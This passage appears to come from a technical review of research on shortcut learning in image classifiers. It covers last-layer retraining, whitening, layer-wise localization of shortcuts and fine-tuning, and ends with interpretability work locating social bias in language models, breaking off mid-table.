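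In CelebA, gender alone is a poor guide to hair colour. Only 24% of the women are blond, so a classifier that called every woman blond and every man not blond would be right 55% of the time. But one that judged women's hair perfectly and never called a man blond would correctly classify about 99.1% of the training images.

Sagawa and colleagues trained ResNet-50 classifiers on Waterbirds and CelebA, starting from networks that had learned general visual features from ImageNet. Average test accuracy was 97.3% on Waterbirds, but accuracy on the worst group was 60.0%. On CelebA, the average was 94.8% and the worst group 41.1%. Training accuracy was at least 99.9% for every group, so the networks had fitted the rare examples without learning a rule that worked on new ones, much like the classifiers trained on imbalanced CIFAR10.

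The researchers then tried group DRO, which minimises the loss of the worst-performing group instead of the average loss. On CelebA it changed nothing at first, because the network already fitted every training image and no group had any loss left to reduce. Group DRO with very strong weight decay raised worst-group accuracy to 86.7%. The same decay made ordinary training worse. On Waterbirds, it lowered worst-group accuracy from 60.0% to 21.3%, and the network no longer fitted most of the rare training images. This agrees with the two-weight network, where decay removes rare patterns first.

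### A new readout on the old features

Kirichenko, Izmailov and Wilson (2022) found in *Last Layer Re-Training is Sufficient for Robustness to Spurious Correlations* that networks with such failures had often learned good representations, although many researchers had taken the failures as a sign of poor ones. They trained a classifier on Waterbirds and tested it on birds with their original backgrounds and on the same birds against plain grey. Worst-group accuracy was 73.8% with the backgrounds and 93.7% without them. For a classifier that had never seen a bird on the unusual background, it rose from 38.4% to 94%. Training on grey backgrounds from the start gave 95.5%, which is only slightly higher.

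The score for a full picture was close to the score for the bird alone plus the score for the background alone, as in the toy bird network, so a strong background term can outweigh a correct bird term. This problem was not specific to backgrounds. When the task was to name the background, the bird became the shortcut, and worst-group accuracy was 77.4%.

If the two terms are separate, a new readout can change their weights. Kirichenko and colleagues froze the feature extractor and trained a new readout on validation images, with equal numbers from each group, which left 133 images per group for Waterbirds and 182 for CelebA. They added a penalty on the absolute size of the weights, which sets many of them to zero, and averaged ten readouts trained on different random subsets. The table also includes two text tasks, MultiNLI and CivilComments. In MultiNLI, words such as "never" suggest that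 two sentences contradict each other, and in CivilComments, comments that mention groups such as women or Muslims are more often toxic.

| Dataset and starting point | Worst group, original readout | Worst group, new readout |
|---|---|---|
| Waterbirds, pretrained on ImageNet | 74.9% | 92.9% |
| Waterbirds, random weights | 6.9% | 53.9% |
| CelebA, pretrained on ImageNet | 46.9% | 88.3% |
| CelebA, random weights | 39.8% | 85.0% |
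| MultiNLI, pretrained BERT | 65.9% | 74.7% |
| CivilComments, pretrained BERT | 55.6% | 70.1% |

These results matched or came close to those of group DRO, which needs group labels for the whole training set. With the new readout, average accuracy fell from 98.1% to 94.2% on Waterbirds and from 95.3% to 91.3% on CelebA, because the shortcut helps on a typical training image.

Much of the success on Waterbirds comes from pretraining on ImageNet. A new readout on a network pretrained only on ImageNet reached 88.7%. A network starting from random weights could not learn good bird features from the 4,795 Waterbirds training images, and no readout could make up for that. On CelebA, which has 34 times as many training images, the network learned to recognise blond hair almost as well without pretraining as with it.

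The new readout needs examples that the feature extractor hasn't already fitted. A network can fit a rare training image individually, and that image's vector may then be a poor guide to the vectors of new images of the same kind. On CelebA, Kirichenko and colleagues got a worst-group accuracy of 80.7% when they reused training images for the readout, and 89.0% when they withheld the minority groups from the feature extractor and used them only for the readout.

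### Dominoes: zero accuracy, readable features

In the Dominoes datasets, the shortcut is much easier to learn than the core feature. The top half of each image shows a handwritten 0 or 1. The bottom half shows a 7 or a 9, a coat or a dress, or a car or a truck, depending on the dataset, and these pairs are harder to tell apart. The bottom half defines the label, and the top half agrees with it in 95%, 99% or 100% of the training images. Kirichenko and colleagues trained small ResNets on these datasets from random weights.

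When the correlation was 100%, the networks relied entirely on the top half of the image and misclassified every mismatched test image. Yet a new readout on the same features distinguished 7s from 9s with 99% accuracy, even in the worst group. It also distinguished coats from dresses well, but not cars from trucks.

In a control experiment, the researchers trained networks on the top halves alone, so nothing in training rewarded learning about the harder objects, and then fitted new readouts for the bottom halves. These reached 92.5% on the digits, 92.1% on the clothes and 61.4% on the vehicles. For clothes and vehicles, the networks trained on full images with a perfect shortcut did no better. Filters learned for 0s and 1s can apparently be used to distinguish coats from dresses, just as Lampinen and colleagues could decode a simple property from an untrained network. Only the result for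 digits shows that a network learned more about the core feature than its shortcut required.

The evidence is much stronger when the shortcut has exceptions. When 1% of training images were mismatched, new readouts beat the control on all three datasets and nearly matched networks trained without any shortcut. A similar test used digits in five classes and five colours. When colour matched the class in 99.5% of training images, a new readout raised worst-group accuracy from 0% to 80.4%. When colour matched in 95% of images, it raised accuracy from 40.8% to 91.6%, close to the 94.5% of a network trained on randomly coloured digits.

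### Why the original readout prefers the shortcut

Part of the answer is variance. Holstege, Wouters and colleagues (2026), in *Whitening Improves Robustness to Spurious Correlations in Linear Probes*, studied linear readouts trained with a small penalty on large weights. Let *v_k* be how much the readout relies on direction *k*, measured by how far that direction typically moves the score, and let *σ_k*² be the variance of the representation along it. To move the score by *v_k*, the readout needs a weight of *v_k*/*σ_k*, so the penalty is

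$$\lVert w\rVert^2=\sum_k \frac{v_k^2}{\sigma_k^2}$$

If the background varies five times as widely as the bird, relying on the background incurs one twenty-fifth of the penalty on squared weights. The easy and common features that take up most of the latent space therefore also incur the smallest penalty.

In a simulation with 1,000 examples, the shortcut had five times the scale of the core feature and matched the correct label in 90% of the examples. The ordinary readout used the shortcut to classify that 90% and fitted the other 100 or so examples using irrelevant noise features. This reproduces the pattern in Waterbirds, where training accuracy is perfect but accuracy on new images from the rare groups is poor.

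Whitening the representation makes all directions vary equally, and it needs no group labels. For a simulation like this one with many noise features, the researchers' theorem implies that after whitening, the core feature typically moves the score by 0.97 and the shortcut by 0.02. The core feature has more influence because it fits all the examples, while the shortcut fits only 90%. Whitening also improved robustness on standard benchmarks. But it removes only the advantage that comes from variance, so it doesn't protect against a shortcut that predicts the training labels better than the core feature.

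The composition of the retraining data matters too. Earlier work had reported that a new readout helps even when its training images are as unbalanced as the original ones. In *On the Unreasonable Effectiveness of Last-layer Retraining*, Hill, LaBonte and colleagues (2025) suspected that neural collapse explained this, but their experiments did not support the idea. If each class shrinks to a point dominated by its largest group, the original readout cannot learn from how rare examples spread out, whereas a readout trained on new images can. On four benchmarks, however, the classes had not collapsed within the usual length of training.

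The gains came instead from better balance between the groups. Training a new readout on images with the same group proportions as the training set brought no improvement. Methods that appear to work without group labels balance the groups indirectly. One weights each example by e^(−*γp*), where *p* is the probability the original network gave to the correct class. With *γ* = 5, an image given a probability of 10% counts 86 times as much as one from the same class given 99%. This gives the rare groups more weight because the badly classified images come largely from them.

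### Robust training mostly changes the weights

If ordinary training already learns the core features, methods such as group DRO may work because they produce a better readout. Izmailov, Kirichenko and colleagues (2022), in *On Feature Learning in the Presence of Spurious Correlations*, tested this by giving every trained network a new readout. On Waterbirds, worst-group accuracy was 68.8% after ordinary training and 90.6% after group DRO. With new readouts, the figures were 91.1% and 90%. Across six datasets, including satellite images and chest X-rays, no robust method kept an advantage of more than one or two percentage points.

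Architecture and pretraining mattered more. Networks with higher average accuracy generally also had higher worst-group accuracy after retraining. Izmailov and colleagues fine-tuned ConvNeXt, a more modern pretrained network, in the ordinary way and then replaced its readout, reaching worst-group accuracies of 97% on Waterbirds and 92% on CelebA.

A new readout did less to change what ImageNet classifiers rely on in general. Kirichenko and colleagues used pictures whose texture and shape suggest different objects, such as a cat with an elephant's skin. A standard ResNet-50 classified by shape in 21.4% of cases. Training a new readout on images with scrambled textures raised this to 34.0%. Training the whole network on those images raised it to 81.4%, so the new readout achieved only about a fifth of that gain.

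### When the core feature is mixed or noisy

In *Is Last Layer Re-Training Truly Sufficient for Robustness to Spurious Correlations?*, Le, Schlötterer and Seifert (2023) tried last-layer retraining on photographs of skin lesions. Nearly half of the benign training images showed a coloured patch stuck to the skin, and none of the malignant ones did. Retraining raised accuracy on malignant lesions without a patch from 64.4% to 85.8%, but lowered accuracy on benign lesions without a patch from 94.3% to 77.7%.

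Maps of where individual neurons respond suggest that the patch still influenced the new readout. The readout ignored neurons that responded only to patches and kept some that responded only to lesions. But it also kept neurons that responded to the lesion when there was no patch and switched to the patch when there was one. A readout gives each neuron a single weight, so it can't keep such a neuron's response to the lesion and drop its response to the patch. Le and colleagues caution that the maps may be inaccurate and that the finding may not extend to other datasets.

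The new readout correctly classified 98.6% of malignant lesions with a patch, a much higher share than of malignant lesions without one. No real images of malignant lesions with patches existed, so the researchers had pasted the patches in digitally. The readout may have learned to tell pasted patches from real ones, which would be another shortcut.

Another objection concerns the features themselves. Ye, Zou and Zhang (2023), in *Freeze then Train*, argue that ordinary training learns the core feature well only if it predicts the training labels more reliably than the spurious one. In their linear model, the core feature predicts the label with an error of variance *η*²_core, and the spurious feature with an error of variance *η*²_spu. The best training prediction combines them, giving the core feature the share

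$$\alpha=\frac{\eta_{\text{spu}}^2}{\eta_{\text{core}}^2+\eta_{\text{spu}}^2}$$

If the variances are 1 for the core feature and 4 for the spurious one, the core feature's share is 0.8. If they are reversed, it is 0.2. Suppose that in the second case the network stores only this mixture, and the spurious feature becomes pure noise on new data. A new readout then has to multiply the mixture by 5 to restore the core feature to full strength, which also multiplies the noise. The researchers prove that, for networks with two linear layers, the error after retraining approaches the best possible value when the core feature is much less noisy than the spurious one, and can far exceed it when the core feature is much noisier.

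They tested this by flipping labels and found that ordinary training can damage good pretrained features. If 10% of the Waterbirds labels are wrong but the background still matches the recorded label 95% of the time, the background predicts that label better than the bird does. With correct labels, training on Waterbirds improved worst-group accuracy after retraining by 1.8 percentage points over the untouched ImageNet features. With 10% of labels flipped, it reduced accuracy by 5.5 points. On CelebA, the benefit shrank from 2.5 points to 0.5.

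Their remedy is to freeze some of the pretrained features, chosen by principal component analysis without using the labels, and train the rest normally. With 10% of labels flipped, this gave a worst-group accuracy of 92.4% on Waterbirds, compared with 87.6% for ordinary training. Both results used new readouts.

### A theorem in which the shortcut wins

In *SGD Provably Prioritizes a Shortcut Spurious Feature in the XOR Model*, LaBonte and Muthukumar (2026) mathematically analyzed the training of a small nonlinear network. Each input is a list of *d* numbers, each 1 or −1. The label is 1 if the first two numbers differ and −1 if they are the same (the XOR rule). The third number equals the label in all but a fraction *λ* of examples, and the remaining numbers are random. The network has one hidden layer of ReLU neurons, and gradient descent trains both layers together from small random weights,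 using a large batch of fresh examples at each step.

Early in training, the weights for the shortcut and for XOR both grow exponentially. But the third digit predicts the label by itself, while the first two predict it only when a neuron combines them. This gives the shortcut a head start of roughly a factor of √*d*, which is 100 when there are 10,000 digits.

The shortcut then suppresses XOR by making the loss small. Let *γ* be the margin, the score in favour of the correct label. Each example's gradient is proportional to 1/(1 + *e^γ*), so it shrinks as the margin grows. If the network relies on the shortcut alone, the margin is about *γ* for ordinary examples and −*γ* for the exceptions. Ordinary examples strengthen the shortcut and exceptions weaken it, so the net push is proportional to

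$$\frac{1-\lambda}{1+e^{\gamma}}-\frac{\lambda}{1+e^{-\gamma}}$$

This reaches zero when *γ* = ln((1 − *λ*)/*λ*), which is 2.2 for 10% exceptions and 4.6 for 1%. Both kinds of example fit XOR, so its two terms add up instead. Their sum starts at 0.5 and falls to 2*λ*(1 − *λ*) by the time the shortcut stops growing, which is 0.18 with 10% exceptions and 0.02 with 1%. Rarer exceptions therefore leave a weaker training signal for learning the rule that would explain them.

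The theorem covers the case where the share of exceptions shrinks faster than 1/ln *d* as the number of digits grows. In this case, the shortcut keeps growing throughout training. After about (ln *d*)/*η* steps, where *η* is the learning rate, accuracy approaches 100% on ordinary examples and 0% on exceptions. Without the shortcut, the same number of steps would be enough to learn XOR. With the shortcut present, the weights for XOR have barely grown by then, so a new readout could use little more than what the random starting weights provided.

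The theorem doesn't cover what happens after that point, or cases where the share of exceptions stays fixed. For a fixed share, LaBonte and Muthukumar analysed a single idealised neuron and found that XOR eventually overtakes the shortcut. In their simulations with 100 digits, XOR remained suppressed with 10% exceptions. With a larger share, several neurons began to learn it around step 500. The network then used some neurons for XOR and others for the shortcut, which it never fully forgot. A new readout could easily separate the two groups, unlike the mixed neurons in the skin classifier.

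This network gets new examples in every batch, so it can't memorise its exceptions as a Waterbirds classifier can by training repeatedly on the same 56 waterbirds on land.

### Telling the two faults apart

Training a new readout on balanced, unseen examples can also help determine whether a fault lies in the readout or the feature extractor, if there is a suitable network for comparison. On Waterbirds, the pretrained network reached 92.9% with a new readout, while a network trained on balanced backgrounds from the start reached 91.9%. The fault therefore lay almost entirely in the readout. When the network started from random weights, most of the fault lay in the feature extractor.

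The problem is more likely to be in the readout when the network has good pretrained features or plenty of data, the training set includes some exceptions to the shortcut, and the core feature predicts the labels at least as reliably as the shortcut. It is more likely to be in the feature extractor when there are almost no exceptions, when label errors make the shortcut the better predictor, or when the same neurons respond to both features. A rise in worst-group accuracy doesn't rule out this overlap, as the skin lesion example shows.

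Finding a shortcut in the latent space doesn't show that the network relies on it. In *Towards Utilising a Range of Neural Activations for Comprehending Representational Associations*, O'Mahony, Nikolov and O'Sullivan (2024) trained networks to recognise squares, ovals and hearts that tended to appear on the left, in the middle and on the right, respectively. When this tendency was weak, the last hidden layer represented position as well as shape, yet the networks recognised shapes in random positions better than networks trained without the correlation.

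## Which layers carry a shortcut

Fitting a new readout can show whether a shortcut's damage lies in the last layer or before it, but not which earlier layers are responsible. In *On Measuring Localization of Shortcuts in Deep Networks*, Tsoy and Konstantinov (2025) split image classifiers into six blocks and measured how much each block contributes to the damage.

Each dataset had a skewed version, in which a property such as the background predicts the label, and a clean version, in which it doesn't. A network trained on skewed images makes more errors on clean test images than one trained on clean images. The aim was to assign this harm, the increase in error, to blocks of the network.

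### Training two networks side by side

Each block in a network adapts to its neighbours during training, so transplanting a finished block into another network would be a poor test. Tsoy and Konstantinov therefore train two networks at once, from the same starting weights. At each step, one network learns from a batch of clean images and the other from skewed versions of the same images. They then copy the blocks under study from the clean network into the other one, overwriting whatever the skewed images changed there. In the resulting mixed network, the copied blocks have learned only from clean images, while the rest have learned from skewed images and adapted to the clean blocks. They also run the experiment in reverse, copying blocks from a skewed network while the rest learn from clean images.

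Let *E* be the error on clean test images and *B* a set of blocks. The two kinds of mixed network split the same harm in two ways:

$$E_{\text{skewed}}-E_{\text{clean}}=\underbrace{(E_{\text{skewed}}-E_{B\text{ clean}})}_{\text{encoding by }B}+(E_{B\text{ clean}}-E_{\text{clean}})$$

$$E_{\text{skewed}}-E_{\text{clean}}=\underbrace{(E_{B\text{ skewed}}-E_{\text{clean}})}_{\text{forgetting by }B}+(E_{\text{skewed}}-E_{B\text{ skewed}})$$

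Encoding of spurious features is the harm that disappears when *B* is trained on clean images and the rest of the network on skewed ones. Forgetting of core features is the harm that remains when the two sets of images are swapped.

Suppose a network trained on clean images misclassifies 5% of the test images and one trained on skewed images misclassifies 25%, so the harm is 20 percentage points. If a clean feature extractor with a readout trained on skewed images has an error of 7%, encoding by the extractor is 25 − 7 = 18 points, or 90% of the harm. If a skewed extractor with a readout trained on clean images has an error of 10%, forgetting by the extractor is 10 − 5 = 5 points, or 25% of the harm. A better readout can't repair those 5 points. The two percentages come from different experiments, so they don't have to add up to 100%.

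The study covers three shortcuts: the background in Waterbirds, gender in CelebA, and a watermark in CIFAR-10, where a handwritten digit blended into the corner of each photograph indicates the class. Depending on the experiment, Tsoy and Konstantinov replaced either 15 out of 16 or 127 out of 128 clean images with images in which the shortcut always matched the class. They tested three convolutional networks (VGG-11, ResNet-18 and the more modern ConvNeXt-T) and a small image transformer, DeiT-Ti. Block 1 is the initial convolutional layer (or its equivalent in the transformer), block 6 is the readout, and blocks 2 to 5 divide up the layers in between. Unless stated otherwise, the results below are for networks pretrained on ImageNet, then trained with the stronger skew (127 out of 128), the more visible watermark and AdamW, a common variant of gradient descent.

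### No single block explains the harm

On clean CIFAR-10 images, ResNet-18 had an error of 4.3% after clean training and 25.3% after skewed training. Keeping only block 5 clean removed 66% of this increase, lowering the error to about 11%. Keeping a single block clean did not remove the whole increase in any network, and the largest reduction was 78%, from block 4 of ConvNeXt-T on Waterbirds.

Adding up the six single-block shares gives totals that make little sense as a division of blame:

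| Network | Watermark (CIFAR-10) | Background (Waterbirds) | Gender (CelebA) |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeiT-Ti | 151% | 100% | 15% |
| ResNet-18 | 144% | 103% | 0% |
| VGG-11 | 108% | 131% | −60% |
| ConvNeXt-T | 136% | 143% | 12% |

In the reverse experiment, where a single block learned from skewed images and the other five from clean ones, usually less than 10% of the harm remained. The two exceptions were both for block 5 of ResNet-18, where 21% remained on Waterbirds and 24% on CelebA, though the CelebA figure has a standard error of 14 points. For each network and dataset, the six forgetting shares add up to between 1% and 27%.

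Interactions between blocks can make their shares of the harm add up to more or less than 100%, depending on how the shares are measured. Suppose a network has two blocks, and the skew causes 20 points of harm if both blocks learn from skewed images, 2 points if only the first does and 4 if only the second does. Keeping the first block clean removes 16 points, or 80%, and keeping the second clean removes 18 points, or 90%. These shares add up to 170%. Leaving only the first block skewed causes 10% of the harm and leaving only the second skewed causes 20%, which adds up to 30%. The remaining 14 points arise only when one block passes on the spurious feature and the other uses it.

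CelebA seems to be the opposite case. Keeping one block clean hardly helped, perhaps because the other blocks could still pick up gender and pass it on. Anyone who tested the blocks by cleaning one at a time would conclude that none of them mattered. Similarly, switching off single neurons in Llama failed to reveal the group that handles "an".

Training one block on clean data can increase the error. When block 5 of VGG-11 learned from clean CelebA images and the rest from skewed ones, the error rose from 21.3% to 32.5%. Tsoy and Konstantinov think that the clean block is badly suited to carrying information about gender, so the other blocks pass it through by mixing it with the features for hair colour, which corrupts those features. They consider this explanation plausible but did not test it further.

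Two mixed networks can have the same blocks trained on the same kind of images and still behave differently, depending on which part adapts to the other. Consider two versions of ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10 in which the first five blocks, the extractor, learn from skewed images and the readout learns from clean ones. If the extractor trains around a readout copied from a clean network, the error is about 25%, almost as bad as with no clean block at all. If the readout instead trains on top of an extractor copied from a skewed network, the error is about 9%. An extractor can learn to send the watermark along directions that a clean readout already uses, while a readout that adapts to a skewed extractor can learn to give the watermark less weight.

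Which layer carries the shortcut depends on the measure. The encoding figures show which block to protect during training, and the forgetting figures show how much damage a skewed block does by itself.

### Adding blocks from the input upwards

To account for the interactions, Tsoy and Konstantinov also studied growing groups of blocks. They kept block 1 clean, then blocks 1 and 2, then blocks 1 to 3, and recorded how much more of the harm disappeared each time. They did the same for forgetting, with growing groups of skewed blocks. The table shows these increments, which add up to 100%, for ResNet-18.

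| Increment | Block 1 | Block 2 | Block 3 | Block 4 | Block 5 | Block 6 (readout) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Encoding, watermark | 2% | 11% | 26% | 46% | 16% | 0% |
| Encoding, background | 7% | 12% | 19% | 27% | 35% | 0% |
| Encoding, gender | 1% | −3% | 9% | 23% | 65% | 6% |
| Forgetting, watermark | 0% | 1% | 2% | 2% | 19% | 76% |
| Forgetting, background | 1% | 1% | 1% | 3% | 29% | 67% |
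| Forgetting, gender | 0% | 0% | 1% | 3% | 16% | 80% |

The networks encode watermarks earlier than gender. In all four, block 5 accounts for 59–65% of the encoding of gender but 3–16% of that of the watermark. This fits the general progression from simple patterns to more abstract properties, since a digit in a fixed corner takes less processing to recognise than a person's gender. The transformer encodes shortcuts earlier than the convolutional networks, with 80% of the watermark's encoding in blocks 2 and 3.

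An extractor trained on clean images seems to pass little information about the watermark to the readout. When the first five blocks of ResNet-18 were trained on clean images and the readout on skewed ones, the network misclassified 4.2% of test images in which the watermark always matched the correct class, compared with 0.3% for a network trained entirely on skewed images. Protecting the extractor therefore also lowers accuracy on images where the shortcut holds.

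The readout accounts for 67–88% of the forgetting across the four networks and three datasets. "Forgetting" is an odd name for this part, because the readout computes no new features. By the definition above, its increment is the harm that disappears when the readout of a skewed network learns from clean images instead. This agrees with the earlier experiments on last-layer retraining. A clean readout couldn't undo the other 12–33% of the harm. On Waterbirds, it would reduce the error of the skewed ResNet-18 from 18.2% to about 7.5%, while a fully clean network reaches 2.1%.

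These increments depend on the order in which the blocks join the group. The readout accounts for most of the forgetting because it joins last, when every block before it is already skewed. A skewed readout with five clean blocks before it causes less than 1% of the harm.

#### What moves the profile

Tsoy and Konstantinov calculated how much of the variation in these profiles each experimental choice explains. For encoding, the dataset explains 45.7% and the architecture 26.3%. For forgetting, the choice of optimiser explains 33.5% and the frequency of the skew 21.0%. (The paper also gives combined figures, but they differ between its introduction and its results. Dataset and architecture together explain 87.0% of the variation in encoding according to the introduction and 83.8% according to the results.)

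Pretraining also affects which layers encode a shortcut. In the pretrained transformer, block 1 accounted for about 1% of the encoding of the strong watermark. When the researchers trained the transformer from random weights, block 1 accounted for 24% of the encoding of the strong watermark and 75% of the encoding of a fainter one. Pretrained early layers already compute useful general features, so fine-tuning may change them less. In networks trained from random weights, the optimiser explained only 2.1% of the variation in forgetting, so its influence seems specific to fine-tuning.

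It's unclear how far these results carry over to larger models or to biases that nobody planted. All four networks are small by current standards, and the shortcuts are artificially strong. The method also needs a clean version of the skewed dataset. Researchers can make one for an image dataset by pasting in different backgrounds, but it's hard to make one when the bias runs through a whole collection of text.

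### Depth profiles from X-rays and sound

Other researchers have looked for shortcuts at different depths by fitting classifiers to the output of each layer. This takes less compute than training mixed networks but, like any probe, can't show what causes the errors.

Boland, Tsaftaris and Dahdouh (2025), in *Preventing Shortcut Learning in Medical Image Analysis through Intermediate Layer Knowledge Distillation*, altered chest X-rays by adding artificial shortcuts that matched the diagnosis perfectly. They trained ResNet-18 on the altered images and measured how confidently a probe at each layer predicted the diagnosis. When the shortcut was faint noise spread over the whole image, the probes were far more confident from the earliest layers than probes on a network trained on unaltered images. When it was a small square, the excess confidence was slight until the later layers. Like the difference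 between watermarks and gender, this suggests that a shortcut appears at the depth where the network can first recognise it.

Using the audio benchmark *SpurAudio*, Abu Ayoub, Tukan and Mualem (2026) found an effect in even earlier layers. They mixed sounds such as coughing or a crow's call with backgrounds such as rain or a siren. A classifier had to learn five new classes from one or five examples of each, then label new recordings. They compared its accuracy when each class kept its backgrounds and when the backgrounds changed, and repeated this using the output of each stage of the network.

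In a small convolutional network, the gap was already 5–8 percentage points at the first stage. In ResNet-12, a deeper network, the gap after the first block was also 5–8 points with five examples per class, but with one example per class it ranged from less than 0.1 to 2.8 points, depending on the classifier. Abu Ayoub and colleagues conclude that networks encode spurious background correlations throughout their layers. But the background is part of the recording, so a classifier working on the raw sound might show a gap too. An early gap shows that a classifier can use background information at that stage, which is weaker evidence than the experiments with mixed networks, where the share of the harm from particular layers was measured. The recordings are also synthetic mixtures, with the background always 8 decibels quieter than the main sound.

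### Layer-specific learning rates and freezing

If a shortcut affected only one part of a network, an engineer could retrain that part and freeze the rest. Lee, Chen and colleagues (2022), in *Surgical Fine-Tuning Improves Adaptation to Distribution Shifts*, tried this by retraining one block at a time on a small set of images from the new conditions. The best block to retrain depended on what had changed. It was the first block for blurred or noisy images, a middle block when the classes contained new kinds of object, and the last layer for Waterbirds and CelebA. Retraining the best block gave 86.2% accuracy on CelebA, compared with 82.2% for retraining the whole network, and 89.9% compared with 88.0% on Waterbirds.

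The best part of a network to retrain may be different from the part that is damaged. Lee and colleagues added noise to the weights of one block of a working classifier, then retrained each block in turn. When the noise was in the first block, retraining that block restored accuracy to 92.5%, while retraining the last layer gave only 33.7%. But when the noise was in the last layer, retraining the block before it worked just as well as retraining the last layer (92.0% and 91.8%, respectively).

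Finding the best block by trial and error takes one training run per block. Lee and colleagues also tested an automatic rule that gives each group of weights a learning rate based on the size of its gradient relative to the size of the weights:

$$\text{relative gradient norm}=\frac{\lVert g\rVert}{\lVert\theta\rVert}$$

Here *g* is the gradient and *θ* the weights. The rule matched or beat full retraining on all seven datasets, but accuracy was identical on Waterbirds and CelebA, the two with natural-image shortcuts.

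Tsoy and Konstantinov asked whether their measurements could guide such choices when only skewed data are available. They retrained networks with the learning rate of one or two blocks tripled or cut to a third, or with the weight decay multiplied or divided by ten. They also tried freezing every block but one for most of the training. They then tried to predict how much of the harm each change removed, using a regression on the blocks' encoding and forgetting shares and a few facts such as whether the change involved the last layer. The regression explained 54% of the variation in success for lower learning rates, 36% for higher ones, 32% for freezing and at most 7% for changes in weight decay.

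The predicted gains are small, however. For a middle block with 60% of the encoding and no forgetting, the fitted formula implies that cutting the learning rate to a third would remove about 6% of the harm. Because the profiles differ so much between datasets and architectures, Tsoy and Konstantinov conclude that engineers should choose layer-specific learning rates and which layers to freeze separately for each combination. Engineers still use layer-specific learning rates for other purposes. For example, *Breaking Spurious Correlations via Generative Randomization and Cross-Variant Self-Supervised Learning* (2026) uses them to protect features that an earlier training stage made insensitive to the background.

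Boland and colleagues avoided choosing a single layer. They trained a "teacher" network on a fifth of the X-rays, without any shortcut, and a "student" on the rest, with the shortcut. The student learned the diagnoses and also learned to match the teacher's predictions, either only at its final output or also at probes attached to its intermediate layers. They compared how often the student detected disease when the shortcut agreed with the diagnosis and when it conflicted. With squares in a fixed position as the shortcut, the difference was 100 percentage points after ordinary training, 66 when the student matched only the teacher's final output, and 8 when it also matched the teacher at five intermediate layers. They picked five new layers at random for each pass through the data, which worked about as well as using all 17.

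## Locating social bias inside language models

Because there is no unbiased version of web text to train on, researchers looking for social bias in language models usually start with a trained model, change part of its activity while it processes a prompt, and check whether the bias changes. They examine whole blocks as well as smaller parts, including single neurons and the connections between components.

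### Patching one connection

Activation patching compares two prompts that differ only in the property under study. *Localized, unstable, and entangled*, an October 2026 study of "us versus them" bias, pairs the clean prompt "Consider yourself liberals. We are so" with the corrupted prompt "Consider yourself abc. We are so". Its score is the total probability of positive words minus that of negative words among the model's top predictions for the next word.

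Suppose the clean prompt scores 0.30 in an invented model. To find out how much the feed-forward layer in block 8 contributes through one attention head in block 10, a researcher would take three steps:

1. Run the model on both prompts and store the feed-forward layer's output for each.
2. Run the clean prompt again, but replace the clean output with the corrupted one in the input to that attention head. This works because the head's input is a sum of earlier components' outputs. All other components still receive the clean output.
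3. Compare the scores. If the score falls from 0.30 to 0.25, this connection, called an edge, has an effect of 0.05.

By the study's count, GPT-2 Small has 32,491 edges and Llama-3 8B has 542,257, and each one needs its own run for every prompt pair. Syed, Rager and Conmy (2023), in *Attribution Patching Outperforms Automated Circuit Discovery*, replaced these runs with an estimate from the gradient:

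$$\Delta L \approx (e_{\text{corrupted}}-e_{\text{clean}})^{\top}\,\frac{\partial L}{\partial e_{\text{clean}}}$$

Here *L* is the score and *e* is the vector sent along the edge. If *e* is (1, 2) for the clean prompt and (0.5, 1) for the corrupted one, and the gradient is (0.1, 0.05), the estimated change is −0.5 × 0.1 − 1 × 0.05 = −0.10. Two forward passes and one backward pass give the estimates for all edges at once.

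The estimate assumes that the score changes at a constant rate from the clean vector to the corrupted one. In the example, the estimate is twice the true effect. Syed and colleagues found a similar exaggeration in a small transformer that completes documentation for Python code, where the estimates explained only 27% of the variance in the true effects. The estimates were more useful for ranking edges. On two of three tasks, the ranking was better than earlier automated methods at recovering circuits (sets of edges that together perform a task) that other researchers had identified. Syed and colleagues suggest using the gradient to discard most edges and then testing the rest with real patching.

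### The case for a location

Chandna, Bashir and Sen (2025), in *Dissecting Bias in LLMs*, used the gradient method on GPT-2 Small, GPT-2 Large and Llama-2. The models completed sentences such as "Afghan people are so" for 224 nationalities and "The doctor did a mistake, and everyone scolded" for 320 professions. To corrupt the prompts, the researchers replaced the nationality with "Emirati", for which they had seen no bias, and the profession with "broadcaster", for which predictions were the most gender-neutral.

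The important edges clustered in layers 2–6 of GPT-2 Small and in layers 0–11 and 30–31 of Llama-2. Chandna and colleagues conclude that bias sits in a few layers and edges, but the Llama-2 layers make up 14 of the model's 32. Lowering the bias measure by 90% also took up to 40% of the top-ranked edges in GPT-2 Small and Llama-2, and 60% in GPT-2 Large.

Raimondi, Dalbagno and Gabbrielli (2025), in *Analysing Moral Bias in Finetuned LLMs through Mechanistic Interpretability*, studied the Knobe effect, people's tendency to call a side effect intentional more readily when it is harmful than when it is helpful. Three models rated intention from 0 to 10 in 80 scenarios, half with harmful side effects and half with helpful ones. The gap in ratings between the two halves was small before fine-tuning and much larger afterwards. The researchers then ran each scenario through both versions of a model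 and replaced the fine-tuned version's residual stream at one layer with the pretrained version's.

| Model | Gap, pretrained | Gap, fine-tuned | Gap after patching the best layer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 0.24 | 1.60 | 0.00 |
| Mistral-7B | 0.06 | 1.67 | 0.00 |
| Gemma-2-9B | 0.51 | 3.83 | 0.03 |

But patching the residual stream at layer 15 tests the first 15 layers together, because the stream at that point contains everything they have computed. The patched model amounts to the first 15 layers of the pretrained model followed by the remaining layers of the fine-tuned one. The experiment shows that fine-tuning the later layers alone doesn't produce the gap, but the change that matters could be in any of the first 15 layers or spread across all of them.

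The benchmark results also suggest that the patch undoes much more than the moral bias. Average accuracy over four general tests fell by no more than 1.5 percentage points. In Mistral, however, gains of 5.9 and 3.3 points on two tests offset most of a 9.8-point loss on TruthfulQA, which measures resistance to common misconceptions. All three scores moved back towards those of the pretrained model.

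### Bias neurons in four languages

In November 2026, Gamboa, Feng and Lee (2026), in *Social Bias Neurons in Multilingual Language Models*, searched for individual feed-forward neurons behind seven kinds of bias, including gender, religion, age and disability. They used prompts in English, Chinese, German and Filipino. One of their two methods measures the gap between the probabilities of a stereotyped answer *d*₁ and an alternative *d*₂, such as "women" and "men" in "… are always too sensitive about things". It then raises a neuron's activation from zero to its normal value *w* in *m* steps and averages the gradient of the gap along the way:

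$$\text{score}(w)=\frac{w}{m}\sum_{k=1}^{m}\frac{\partial\,[P(d_1\mid \tfrac{k}{m}w)-P(d_2\mid \tfrac{k}{m}w)]}{\partial w}$$

This method samples the gradient at many points, so it is less prone to the error that comes from assuming a constant rate of change. The researchers set the highest-scoring neurons to zero and tested the models on different questions, for which the correct answer was always that the text doesn't give enough information.

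| Model | Bias score before | Bias score after | General accuracy before | General accuracy after |
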